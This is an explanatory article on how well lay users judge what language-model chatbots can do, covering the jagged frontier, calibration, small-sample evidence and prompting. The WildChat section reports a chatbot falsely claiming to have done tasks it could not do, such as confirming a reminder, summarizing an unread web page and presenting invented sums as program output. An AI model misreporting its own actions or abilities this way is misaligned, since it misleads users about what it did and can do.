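# How accurately lay users perceive the limits of language model chatbots

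## What it means to judge a chatbot's limits

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by conversing with it. The ones in wide use today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, statistical systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and produce new text by prediction. Many of the people who use them are lay users, meaning that they have no training in how language models are built or tested. Lay users learn what a chatbot can do largely by using it, and on that basis they decide whether to rely on it for a tax question, a medical worry or a school essay. Researchers in computer science, economics and human–computer interaction now study how accurately these users judge what chatbots can do.

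A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This process can also be used for tasks such as solving puzzles. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) wrote out solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles, as strings of symbols and trained a small model to imitate them, so that predicting the next symbol amounted to predicting the next move. To turn a model into a chatbot, a company trains it further on conversation and adds instructions that the user does not see, safety filters and sometimes tools such as web search.

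The limits of a chatbot are hard to state, partly because it has no fixed task. A spam filter has one job, so its maker can publish an error rate for it. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* lists drafting, summarizing, brainstorming and answering questions among the uses of ChatGPT. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that nobody can list everything a language model might do, and that many real uses, such as answering a firm's client emails, have no benchmark (a standard test with known answers). They add that a benchmark score averages over questions the testers picked, while performance in practice averages over the questions users choose to give the model, and users choose based on what they believe it can do. A wrong belief about the limits therefore lowers the quality of the results even when the model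 stays the same.

A chatbot can also answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another, because the software usually picks each word partly by chance. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, notes that small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the surrounding text can also change whether the answer is right, in ways that are hard to predict. One success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but most users want to know more than that.

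A chatbot's failures can be hard to notice because it can write a polished sentence even when it lacks the relevant fact. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the product may sound confident when it is wrong and may fabricate quotations and studies. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports the same problem after OpenAI gave its GPT-6 model to all ChatGPT users in October 2026. *LifeVal* (2026) compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 everyday consumer tasks. Some kinds of failure varied by model. Only GPT-5.2 ran out of room before giving a final answer, and GPT-6 Astra more often reported that it could not find or verify something. The most stable kind of failure was incorrect information or a bad recommendation, which is also the kind that users can most easily mistake for a success.

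### Capability limits, and what people mistake for them

A capability limit is the boundary between the tasks that a given version of a system does reliably in a given setting and the tasks that it does not. How reliable it must be depends on the task, since one error in twenty is tolerable in birthday rhymes but not in drug doses. Gans builds this into his model as a stakes parameter. The more serious an error is, or the harder an answer is to check, the less uncertainty a user can accept before the tool stops being worth using.

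A judgment about a chatbot's limits also depends on its version and setting. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, solved 3.5% of them from the picture alone and 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-analysis programs. Three people, working without any tools, averaged 96.1%. Anyone who says that Fable 5 "can't do" these puzzles therefore has to specify whether it could run code. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also lists earlier findings in which a larger model, or more steps of reasoning, lowered accuracy on some tasks.

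Users run into other obstacles that feel like capability limits. One is a refusal, in which the chatbot declines a request because of rules the company has set. Someone who is refused help breaking into a neighbour's network learns about those rules, but not whether the chatbot could have helped. Companies can also hold an ability back before anyone asks for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in cybersecurity, and 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI was releasing it slowly because of those abilities, starting with a limited set of organizations. Users outside that initial group could not observe the abilities.

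"I don't know" marks a limit openly, so it is not a refusal in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to 52%. The two models answered about the same share correctly, but o4-mini gave about three wrong answers for every right one, and users had almost no sign of where its knowledge ran out.

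A product restriction comes from the subscription or the settings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was lifting the limit on text chats for free users but keeping limits on file uploads, images and other tools. A chatbot without web access cannot give last night's football score, and one without memory cannot pick up last week's conversation, but the same model may be able to do both once someone changes a setting. Users who meet such a restriction are right that the chatbot cannot do the task at that time, but mistaken if they attribute this to the model.

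A badly worded request is the hardest obstacle to recognize, because the user sees only a bad answer and has to guess whether the wording or the chatbot was at fault. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed participants a diagram for an AI tool to draw and asked how difficult the task seemed. One possible answer was that the tool could do it but the participant could not find the right prompt, and another was that no prompt would work. The two causes are harder to separate in practice, because understanding ordinary requests is part of what people want from a chatbot. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. If this one writer's judgement is right, users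 who reword a request are working around a capability limit, and the bad answer was not wholly their fault.

### The jagged frontier

Chatbots fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, so users can't count on their experience of other people to judge a chatbot's limits. Researchers call this uneven boundary of AI ability a jagged frontier.

In a recent example, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks that involve images in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. The model scored 92.5 on mathematical problems posed in pictures, against 78.7 for people, but only 82.7 on counting the objects in a picture, against 94.0 for people. It therefore beat the human score on a task that takes years of schooling and fell short on one that small children practise. The human scores come from the separate benchmarks, whose participants may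 differ a good deal in skill, so the size of each gap is approximate. OpenAI has since released newer versions, whose limits may differ.

Gans uses the related phrase "jagged intelligence", which he credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for uneven performance on tasks that look alike. He cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Either kind of unevenness makes a single overall grade inadequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws that conclusion for experts too, because abilities vary so widely among tasks and contexts that one metric can hardly capture them.

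### What an accurate picture consists of

A user can judge a chatbot accurately in one respect and inaccurately in another. The crudest measure is whether the user expects more or fewer correct answers than the chatbot gives. A finer measure is discrimination, which is how well the user's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the user is on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. A chatbot gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Anna and Ben each state their confidence in every answer before seeing the solutions.

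| | Confidence in each of the 7 right answers | Confidence in each of the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | 95% | 65% | 86% |

Anna estimates the chatbot's average accuracy exactly right. She is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Seven in ten of the answers to which she gave 70% were correct. But she cannot tell which answers are wrong. If she has time to check three, she must pick them blindly, and on average she will catch 0.9 of the three errors. Ben overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but he catches all three errors if he checks the three answers he trusts least.

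A common measure of discrimination is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. There are 21 such pairs here. Anna scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and Ben scores 1. But Ben's better discrimination helps him only if he acts on it. If he accepts every answer he thinks is more likely right than wrong, he accepts all ten, just as Anna does.

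Gans uses a bridge to show why an average can mislead. The bridge has short spans of 2 metres, which are safe, and long spans of 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would approve the bridge based on the simple average, but should stay off it based on the weighted one. Someone who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans calls that person "calibrated", though the ability he describes is closer to discrimination as defined above. The example is theoretical and doesn't show how well real users see the supports.

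Anna and Ben were judging answers they could see. Users often have to judge how a chatbot will do on a task it has not yet attempted, and their accuracy then depends on how well they generalize from what they have seen. Suppose the ten answers were all about history, and Anna now expects the chatbot to answer seven in ten questions about mortgage payments correctly. If it gets only four right, her average, though perfect for the history answers, has misled her about mortgage payments.

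### "Try it and you will see what it can do"

People are often told to find out what a chatbot can do by trying it. This advice is sensible up to a point, and most people have no practical alternative. In Vafa and colleagues' formal model, users likewise cannot ask a system every possible question, so they ask a few and use the replies to draw conclusions about the rest. Four things have to be true for those conclusions to be sound.

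1. The tries cover the ground.
2. The user can tell success from failure.
3. The user extends the results correctly to untried tasks.
4. The system tried is the one the conclusion is about.

A user's tests of a chatbot cover enough ground if they include the kinds of task on which it fails, with enough wordings and repetitions that a lucky success isn't mistaken for an ability. A person who gave GPT-6 Astra only mathematical diagrams would have no reason to suspect that it has trouble counting. Clumsy tests can also make a chatbot seem less capable than it is, because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a system does for an unskilled user and what it can do for someone who prompts and equips it well.

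Users who cannot tell a chatbot's successes from its failures get bad data from trying it. If a chatbot is right seven times in ten and a user notices only one in three of its errors, the user will count about nine successes in ten tries and about ninety in a hundred. The extra practice makes things worse, because the user becomes much surer of a success rate that is 20 points too high.

A complete record of a chatbot's past answers does not show how it will do on other kinds of questions. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. Although the second model is at least as good as the first on every question, its user ends up with more errors. A user who has seen the first model's narrow range gives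 it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user of the second reasonably concludes that it can do all of mathematics, gives it single-variable calculus as well, and gets wrong answers. How often real users make this mistake depends on what Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function, the rule by which a person who has seen a model's answer to one question revises the belief that it will get another right. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI systems' behaviour carries over from task to task are far off because these systems lack the processes that underlie human performance. This causal argument needs experiments to back it.

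The premise about the system depends on what "ChatGPT" refers to, which varies over time and between users. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from the product (OpenAI, 2026). In August, according to Help Net Security, it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, while paying subscribers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 reached everyone in October. Later that month, access to another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, depended on the user's plan, region and workspace settings, according to the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's release notes, *Versjonsmerknader* (2026). Two people who compare notes on ChatGPT may therefore have used different systems, and someone who tried it in January may have used a different system from the one available in November. Many conclusions also extend beyond the product, to "AI" in general or to what AI will do in ten years. Someone who watched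 a free chatbot miscount the chairs in a photograph has learned something about one model under one set of conditions, and would need other evidence to support these broader conclusions.

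## What people believe about chatbots before they test them

People who open a chatbot for the first time already have expectations of it from news stories, films, friends or years of using search engines. The first few answers change those expectations, but less so when they are firmly held. In an invented example, Clara expects a chatbot to answer nine questions in ten correctly and David expects five in ten, and each is as sure as if they had already seen 20 answers. Both then ask the same five questions and get four right answers. Clara now has the equivalent of 22 right answers out of 25 and expects 88%, while David has the equivalent of 14 out of 25 and expects 56%, so they still disagree by 32 percentage points after seeing the same evidence.

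Earlier beliefs also affect what people conclude from a chatbot's answers. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. People who had studied computer science or used language models heavily took the nonsense for an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and found this uncanny. A novice who interprets an error this way learns little about which tasks the chatbot does badly.

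### How people think a chatbot produces an answer

Chatbots are now the technology people most often associate with AI. In February 2026, 29% of US adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8% named robots or science fiction and 3% named search engines (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Far fewer people can describe how a chatbot works.

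In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds. They published the full data, and Mishra (2026) reports his own analysis of it in *How do people think AI works?*. The most common answer, chosen by 45% of respondents, was that the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% correctly chose that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. In April 2025, 47% of Americans had told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI.

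Regular users did no better on this question. Among them, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. This makes sense, because an answer looks the same on screen whether the chatbot found it or composed it. Of all respondents, 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. Frequent users were more likely to know this, but they may have learned it from the news or at college.

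A multiple-choice question can make opinions look firmer than they are. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people in the United States and India lacked words for how a chatbot arrives at an answer, so they used "thinking" and "reading". People can use these words without believing that the software has a mind. For *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, Verasight asked 353 American adults more directly in September 2025 whether their main AI assistant had intentions. Of these, 37% said that it probably or definitely did, 47% said that it did not and 16% were unsure.

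The database answer is also less wrong for chatbots with web search, which do look things up. Some of the 45% may have had something like this in mind, although even then the model writes the answer from what it finds and can misstate its source.

### Abilities that users take for granted

Researchers can also infer what people believe from their requests, since a person who asks a chatbot to open a link probably thinks it can. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. It could only read and write text, with no web access, no ability to run programs and no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers therefore knew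 that any request that relied on one of these abilities was mistaken.

Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and flagged those likely to show a misconception about chatbots. At least one researcher then read every flagged conversation. Removing duplicates and text in other languages left 754 conversations, and 450 of them contained at least one of eight misconceptions, four of which were common.

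| What the user took for granted | Conversations | Share containing an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages and other online sources | 221 | 25.3% |
| It can work out sums like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% |
| It can produce images, plots or sound | 62 | 62.9% |

Four expectations appeared in fewer than ten conversations each: that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, could reach the user's own computer, knew the latest software versions, or obeyed a "clear" command. All these counts are minimums, since the language models may have missed cases. Some users may have been testing the chatbot with requests they knew were impossible. WildChat's creators think that most of its users had links to the IT community, so the counts are a poor guide to how common these beliefs are among the public.

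The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. It explicitly stated that it could not do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. In others it added a caveat, supplied a Python script instead of the answer, or replied as if it had done the task. One user sent a link to a software documentation page and received "key points" that described a different method. Another asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot confirmed it had set one for 2 p.m. These replies gave the users false evidence about what the chatbot could do. Asking it directly was not reliable either, because it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked.

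O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the same kind of request came from the same internet address more than once. Users at 144 addresses expected the chatbot to read online sources, and at 26 of these (18%) they did so in more than one conversation. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output all came from different addresses. Users may learn from failures they can see, and a missing picture is easier to notice than an invented summary of a web page, which looks much like a real one.

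But people who met a plain refusal may have left, and the logs are not enough to rule this out. Ammari and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. They found that students' engagement suffered at least as much when ChatGPT declined a task before trying it as when it made an outright error.

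Some of these expectations have since come true. In 2023, OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A user who wrongly assumed in early 2023 that a chatbot could run code might be right about today's product without having learned anything. The misconceptions in WildChat are therefore partly out of date, but their cause remains, because chatbots with nearly identical interfaces still have different tools.

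### A chatbot inside a browser

Companies increasingly build chatbots into other products, and users bring their habits from those products to the chatbots. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 students using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, in the sidebar of the Edge browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot. Each student thought aloud while looking up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend visit to a city, then answered questions about how Copilot had produced its answers.

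The students most often pictured a search engine that searched the web for their request and summarized the results. Seymour and colleagues call this surprisingly close to the truth, because Copilot did give the model the results of a Bing search. The interface may have helped students form this picture, since it displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before each answer.

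The students also carried over ideas about search engines that applied less well to Copilot. Many thought that it chose its information by popularity, though they disagreed on whether that meant clicks, search rankings or how often a claim appeared. They commonly expected the same question to produce the same answer later unless the sources had changed, but the wording and even the content can vary by chance. When an answer disappointed them, they frequently blamed their own prompt. Some students put as much detail as possible into their prompts, while others kept them short so that Copilot wouldn't miss anything.

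Nearly all of the 20 students in the study knew that chatbots can make things up, and many said they would check anything important, but in practice a citation was often enough to reassure them. One student who asked a chatbot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme trusted a source because it came from an NHS foundation trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to teach staff how to talk to people in distress, using "SAGE & THYME" as a memory aid. She still thought the claims about thyme were correct because they sounded logical. The students all came from one university, so the study cannot show how common this behaviour is, but it shows that people can know about a limit and still not act on it.

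### How descriptions set expectations

Other people's descriptions of a chatbot change how users judge it. In a 2023 experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some participants that a bot was caring and others that it was manipulative. The two groups judged the same bot differently.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested different ways of describing language models in general. In November 2024 they recruited American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science, of whom 470 remained after the usual attention checks. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Others watched a version that presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, or one that presented them as companions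 with intentions of their own. A comparison group watched no video. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and an explanation of how models learn from data, so they differed in little apart from the central message.

Everyone then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and Chen and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, though they did affect other attitudes, including trust in what the models produce. A few minutes of description can therefore change what people believe about a chatbot before they use it. However, the ratings only partly measure beliefs about limits.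 Memory affects what a chatbot can do, but a person could believe that a chatbot gets tired and still predict its mistakes well.

### Whether a wrong idea of the mechanism means a wrong idea of the limits

Beliefs about a chatbot can concern its mechanism, such as that it looks up answers in a database, or its capabilities, such as that it can open a link or never invents facts. Mishra argues that the two are connected, and that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts are likely to trust it too much. This is reasonable, since a database would return the same answer each time and wouldn't make up an entry. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on beginner programmers whose database-like picture didn't account for the same request producing different programs.

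Mishra's own figures suggest only a weak connection between knowing how a chatbot answers and knowing that it makes things up. In the same poll, 51% of respondents knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up, but only 28% chose the right account of how a chatbot answers. At least 23% therefore picked the right meaning of the word without choosing the right account of the mechanism. Some of them may have guessed. On the other hand, people who had never met the word may still have known that chatbots invent facts.

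People also trust AI answers less than one would expect if they thought of chatbots as databases. Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. The respondents and the product differ from those in the Searchlight poll, so the comparison is rough. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), which reports on an Imagining the Digital Future Center survey of 500 language model users, found that 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves. A person can believe this and still know that the same model miscounts objects in a picture.

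A mistaken belief about how a chatbot works misleads people most when they use it to predict harder cases. The WildChat users who treated the chatbot as a calculator would often have received correct answers to easy sums, which gave them no reason to doubt that belief. But a calculator is as reliable with long sums as with short ones, and this chatbot was not. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot gave two combinations, which it presented as the output of a program. Both added up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list.

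Knowing how a chatbot works is not enough to tell what it can and cannot do. Seymour's students had a fairly good idea of how Copilot worked but still overestimated its citations. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word could even lead people to expect too little. They might assume that such a system could not solve a sliding-tile puzzle, but Bhatia's small model learned to do so by predicting symbols.

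Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less knowledge of what AI is and how it works, tend to be more open to using it. This does not establish that they have a less accurate picture of a chatbot's limits, because people can be open to using a tool without overrating it.

The best evidence that explaining the mechanism helps comes from the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which participants also used a language model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. An attentive reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research found people more sensitive to whether an answer was consistent than to whether it was correct.

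## How much a few tries can reveal

Ten good answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than most people would expect. If a chatbot fails at a given kind of task with probability p, and each try is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, a user has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no failure in ten tries, and needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

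| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in ten tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 26% | 5% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

The fourth row also shows that after ten tries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a chatbot's failure rate is about 26%, because a chatbot that failed 26% of the time would still have ten clean tries in a row about one time in twenty. For longer clean runs, 3 divided by the number of tries is a good approximation of the bound, which falls to about 3% after a hundred clean tries.

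Users who have the same chatbot and ask equally hard questions can also see different failure rates by chance. If 100 people each make ten tries at a failure rate of 5%, about 60 will see no failure, about 31 will see one and about 9 will see two or more. The last group will have seen a failure rate of at least 20%, four times the true rate. All these figures assume that users notice every failure, but real users often miss some.

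### Why it matters where the tries fall

The arithmetic so far uses the same failure rate for every task, but chatbots are much better at some kinds of task than at others. Suppose a chatbot succeeds 98% of the time at nine kinds of task and 40% of the time at a tenth. If a user needs all ten equally often, the chatbot's average success rate is about 92%. Someone who makes ten tries within the nine good kinds has an 82% chance of seeing no failure (0.98^10), and more tries within those nine will never reveal the weak kind.

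Gans builds this unevenness into a mathematical model. The bridge described earlier is a simplified version of it. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The chatbot has the correct answer at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers between them, in effect by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers drift randomly between these points, so the estimates are least reliable in the middle of a gap.

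If a task lies between two known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). In a gap 6 units long, that is about 0.8 one unit from either edge and 1.5 in the middle. The average across a gap is one-sixth of its length, or 1 here.

The known points fall at random, so some gaps are much longer than others. If the average gap is 6 units, a task lies, on average, in a gap of 12 units, because long gaps contain more tasks. The average error users encounter is therefore 2. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give an average error of 1, making the chatbot look twice as reliable as users find it.

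As with the bridge, a user who can tolerate an error of 1.5 would accept the chatbot based on the benchmark figure but should reject it based on the average error in use. Gans's formula implies that about half of all tasks in this example fall within the tolerance. A user who knew which tasks these were could give them to the chatbot and do the rest by hand, which would make the chatbot worth using.

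Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the short ones. A model that improves in this way fails less often but is still uneven.

Users have to acquire local knowledge by testing. In Gans's model, they try a task, check the result and revise their beliefs about tasks that seem similar. Gans derives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains if they always test the task they are least sure about, and the bound falls slowly when tasks differ in many ways. He calls this a "speed limit" on learning, although the bound guarantees a minimum pace rather than a maximum. For example, ten subjects, three lengths of document and three styles of request make 90 combinations, so ten tries leave at least 80 untested. Someone who uses a chatbot only for the same monthly report has far less to learn.

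The factor of two is not an estimate for any actual chatbot, because real tasks do not lie on a line and the factor depends on how Gans scatters the known points. A safer, more general conclusion is that a user's average experience in one area is a poor guide to areas they have not tested.

### How people treat rare events they have not seen

Psychologists studied how people learn odds from small samples well before chatbots existed. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) distinguish decisions based on a description of the risks, such as a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet, from decisions based on experience. People crossing a busy street, for example, usually have only their own experience to go on.

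In a typical experiment, participants see two buttons, and clicking one draws a payoff from its hidden distribution. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes a version in which participants can click as often as they like at no cost before making a single real choice. Researchers then compare their choices with those of people who have read the odds.

*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives the example of a choice between a 10% chance of £10 and a certain £1. Most people who read the odds take the gamble, while most who learn them by drawing outcomes prefer the certain £1. Both options pay £1 on average, but the rare £10 seems to count for more when people read about it than when they discover it themselves. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

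One explanation is that a small sample often misses the rare outcome. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble above has a 48% chance of never seeing the £10. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) attribute this explanation to Fox and Hadar (2006) but argue that it does not account for the whole effect. Ludvig and Spetch (2011) give another reason to doubt that it does. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, they found that description and experience led to different choices even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes, both of which a handful of draws will usually reveal.

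The part of the gap that comes from small samples applies directly to chatbots. A new user's first questions are much like free draws, and most users who ask ten questions will not see a failure that occurs 5% of the time. It is less certain that people also give too little weight to the chatbot failures they do see, because the experiments used gambles with fixed odds and visible payoffs. Chatbot users choose their own questions, which changes the odds, and many have read a warning that the product makes mistakes, so they have a description as well as experience.

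The kind of failure probably matters too. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people underweighted rare outcomes less when they were also extreme. By analogy, a user might soon forget a wrong date in a history answer but remember an invented court case for years.

### When the request is at fault

A chatbot may fail at a task the model can do because of how the request was worded. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023), then at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, notes that a model often fails at a task and then does it correctly after a slight rewording. At the time, adding "think step by step" to a request could get a model to solve whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that it otherwise failed. Bowman concludes that good results on well-designed tests are much more reliable evidence of what a model can do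 than bad ones.

Early studies found that users made many weak requests. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) cites research in which untrained people left requirements out of their prompts or wrote conflicting ones.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people seeking help with software such as PowerPoint and Excel. Ten began with a generic "how to" question, as they might with a search engine. Two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Four were confident in their prompts because the chatbot accepted anything they typed. A chatbot answers vague requests as fluently as precise ones, so users don't get the warning they would get from a program that rejects bad commands.

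People might also struggle because they cannot tell when an answer is wrong, but beginning programmers struggled even when software checked the answers for them. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 students at three institutions wrote and edited prompts for code, and software automatically checked whether the code was correct. The problems were at the students' own level.

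These studies used older models, and newer ones may need less help from users. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) calls differences in prompting expertise a critical barrier to adoption, but the gap could still have narrowed since 2023. Some of the old prompting tricks are now product features. Gans notes that many systems offer a slower "reasoning" mode that uses more computation to reduce errors. Users of this mode do not need to know the right phrase, but they may still need to know when to turn it on.

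The elicitation gap also depends on which tools a system can use, and the part due to tools was still large in 2026. A person who gave Claude Fable 5 the visual puzzles described earlier without letting it run code would have badly underestimated it, however carefully they worded the request.

Rewording a failed request is a quick way to learn more about whether a chatbot can do a task. If it can, and each new wording has an even chance of working, three new wordings will all fail only one time in eight. The chance is higher if the wordings all leave out the same necessary detail. For example, a user who forgets to mention that a letter is for a child may forget it in all three.

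### Giving up after one failure

Some people who have heard big claims about a chatbot ask it trick questions until it gets one wrong, then dismiss it as a toy. If it fails 40% of such questions, there is a 92% chance that it will fail at least one of the first five. That failure reveals little about how the chatbot would handle an ordinary letter or spreadsheet.

Asking hard questions is a sensible way to look for limits. In Gans's account of learning, an efficient tester also asks about the areas of greatest uncertainty. In the example with ten kinds of task, a single question about the kind the chatbot is weak at exposes the weakness 60% of the time, while ten questions about the other kinds cannot expose it. People who ask trick questions go wrong when they apply the result to the other nine kinds of task, at which the chatbot succeeds 98% of the time.

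Dismissing a chatbot can still be the right decision for someone who cannot tell which answers are risky and for whom a single error would be serious, even if the chatbot is good on average. But people who also dismiss it for low-stakes tasks miss out on useful help, and they are unlikely to find out because they get no new evidence once they stop using it. Users who overrate a chatbot keep using it, so they have more chances to see it fail.

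Gans calls a version of this the abstention trap. A user learns to avoid some kind of task, a later model becomes good at it, and the user never finds out because they never try it. His proof assumes that updates make no task worse. Larger models have sometimes lost accuracy on particular tasks, so some caution after an update is justified, but that is a reason to retest the chatbot rather than avoid it.

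Overrating the tool can nevertheless do more damage than underrating it while people are using it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done jointly with an AI system. A worker who overrates the system puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable system then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it puts in too much effort, so output still rises as the system improves, but more slowly. This comparison leaves out people who have stopped using the tool and so gain nothing from better models.

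It is hard to say how many people give up too early. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 survey by the software company GoTo in which 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped and 86% said they were not using AI tools to their full potential. People who dismissed the tools after a poor start might give both answers, but so might people who had used them for months and been disappointed.

### What ten tries can settle

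Ten successes in a row at one kind of task are good evidence that a chatbot is not hopeless at it. A system that failed half the time would succeed at all ten in only one of every 1,024 sets of ten tries. But ten tries barely distinguish a good system from a very good one, since a system with a 5% failure rate succeeds at all ten 60% of the time and one with a 1% failure rate does so 90% of the time. A single failure in ten tries leaves the failure rate even more uncertain, with a 95% interval from below 1% to about 45%.

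Users can learn more from the same number of tries by spreading them across different kinds of task. With the ten kinds above, trying each one once reveals at least one failure 67% of the time, compared with 18% for ten tries within the good kinds. Each kind gets only one try, but a user who sees a failure can test that kind again. If its success rate is 40%, three more tries will all succeed only about 6% of the time.

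What a few tries reveal also depends on the material. Bowman warns that a model can memorize particular examples from its training data without being able to do the task in general. A famous riddle is a poor test because its solution may be in that data. For a user who wants to know whether a chatbot can summarize minutes, the minutes of a meeting they attended are a better test.

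## Whether users can tell a right answer from a wrong one

Users can learn a chatbot's limits only from the failures they notice. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out, and it says two months when her contract requires three. She may miss the error because she doesn't know the rule, in which case she needs another source of information. She may take fluent writing as a sign of truth, and would then do better with a chatbot that admitted its doubts. Or she may never check her contract because she has no reason to look. Most experiments don't separate these causes, but some results point to one of them.

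### Confidence in answers that people cannot judge themselves

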